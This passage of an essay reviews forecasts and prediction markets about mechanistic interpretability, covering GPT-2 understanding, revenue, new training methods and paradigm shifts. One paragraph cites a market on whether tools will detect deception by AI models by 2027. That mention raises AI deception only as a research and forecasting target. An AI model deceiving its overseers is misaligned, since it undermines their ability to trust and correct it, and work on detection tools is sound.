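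A positive result would be a remarkable scientific achievement and would show that at least one language model can be fully understood. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and researchers might understand it fully without learning how to build a better model today. A negative result would be little evidence against intentional design, which requires only enough understanding to choose between lessons.

Gao's later post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that interpretability still has far to go. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise, so they have to use weaker measures. He thinks a possible next step is a fully interpretable counterpart to GPT-1, a small model from 2018. A commenter doubts that full understanding is attainable, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than one person could hold in mind.

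Eric Ho, Goodfire's founder, is much more optimistic, predicting in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. He has a company to promote, but he could be publicly proven wrong within about two years. If he is right, the case for designing models will be much stronger, though developers will still have to show that the designs work better.

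Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, with eight traders. It runs until 2055 and pays out only if researchers come to agree that they understand all of the model, so 33% is the traders' estimate of the chance of that happening, not of the share of the model understood so far. A commenter suggested replacing the market.

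A more popular question is whether anyone will find a useful pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science didn't know about in 2006. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* had 789 traders and stood at 26% in May 2026. The market closes at the end of this month, and Eliezer Yudkowsky will decide the outcome. A yes would support the hope that interpretability can give designers ideas they wouldn't have had otherwise. A no would be weaker evidence against it, because induction heads inspired new architectures even though what they do is simple.

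### Predictions about safety, money and new methods

Amodei's goal for 2027 and his longer bet both concern finding faults in models. If Anthropic can reliably detect most problems by the end of 2027, it will also have better tools for diagnosing failures of capability, but it will still have to work out how to fix them. Manifold's prediction market *AI honesty #3*, on whether tools will be able to detect deception by 2027, stood at 48% in 2025 with 17 traders. A tool that caught 30% of deceptions with almost no false alarms would meet the market's low standard, but it might not make a model more capable.

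Revenue is easier to count but has the same weakness. In September 2025, Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability* implied a 64% chance that some company would earn at least $10 million from it in 2028. An April 2025 copy of the same market implied 42%, and the number of traders rose only from 15 to 16 between the two dates. One or two people can move the price a lot in such a small market. Revenue would also include what consultants earn by showing regulators that an insurer's model doesn't discriminate, so even a billion dollars wouldn't prove that interpretability improves models.

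The title of a closed Manifold market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), can mislead. The market resolved based on the share of problems from a list by Neel Nanda on which someone had recorded any work, whether or not anyone had solved them. That share was 14%, up from 6% in July 2023.

Forecasts about the next big change in AI bear indirectly on this question. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who expects no new trends by 2035 beyond transformers, larger pre-training, reasoning and the use of images and other media. If he is right, interpretability could still contribute a great deal by improving those methods. Dean Ball guesses that between 2029 and 2035 developers will first build systems designed to excel where language models fall short, and the AI safety researcher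 Steven Byrnes puts the next paradigm 5 to 25 years away. We can't tell from either date whether interpretability will lead to the change.

In October 2024, Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave a 72% chance that transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The answer may depend on whether a network made mostly of Mamba layers with a few attention layers counts as a transformer, and it won't show where the design came from.

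In 2024 a forecaster who posts as teortaxesTex predicted that a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The same collection of predictions rates this as false but close, because a DeepSeek model with similar scores came out in the fourth quarter. Similarly, if interpretability misses a target by a few months, forecasters should change their dates more than their view of whether interpretability will eventually matter.

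Jack Gallagher's prediction is a better model for a market on the forecast itself, because he named a method, a date and a sign of adoption that people could check. In October 2024 he bet that within a year most developers would stop using Adam, then the standard algorithm for adjusting weights in training. The collection rates this as partly correct, because a rival called Muon became popular and Moonshot used it for Kimi K2. A comparable question about interpretability would be whether, by the end of 2028, any of the ten most capable open models will use a change that came from studying a network's internals and that outsiders find to be as useful as having at least 1.3 times the compute.
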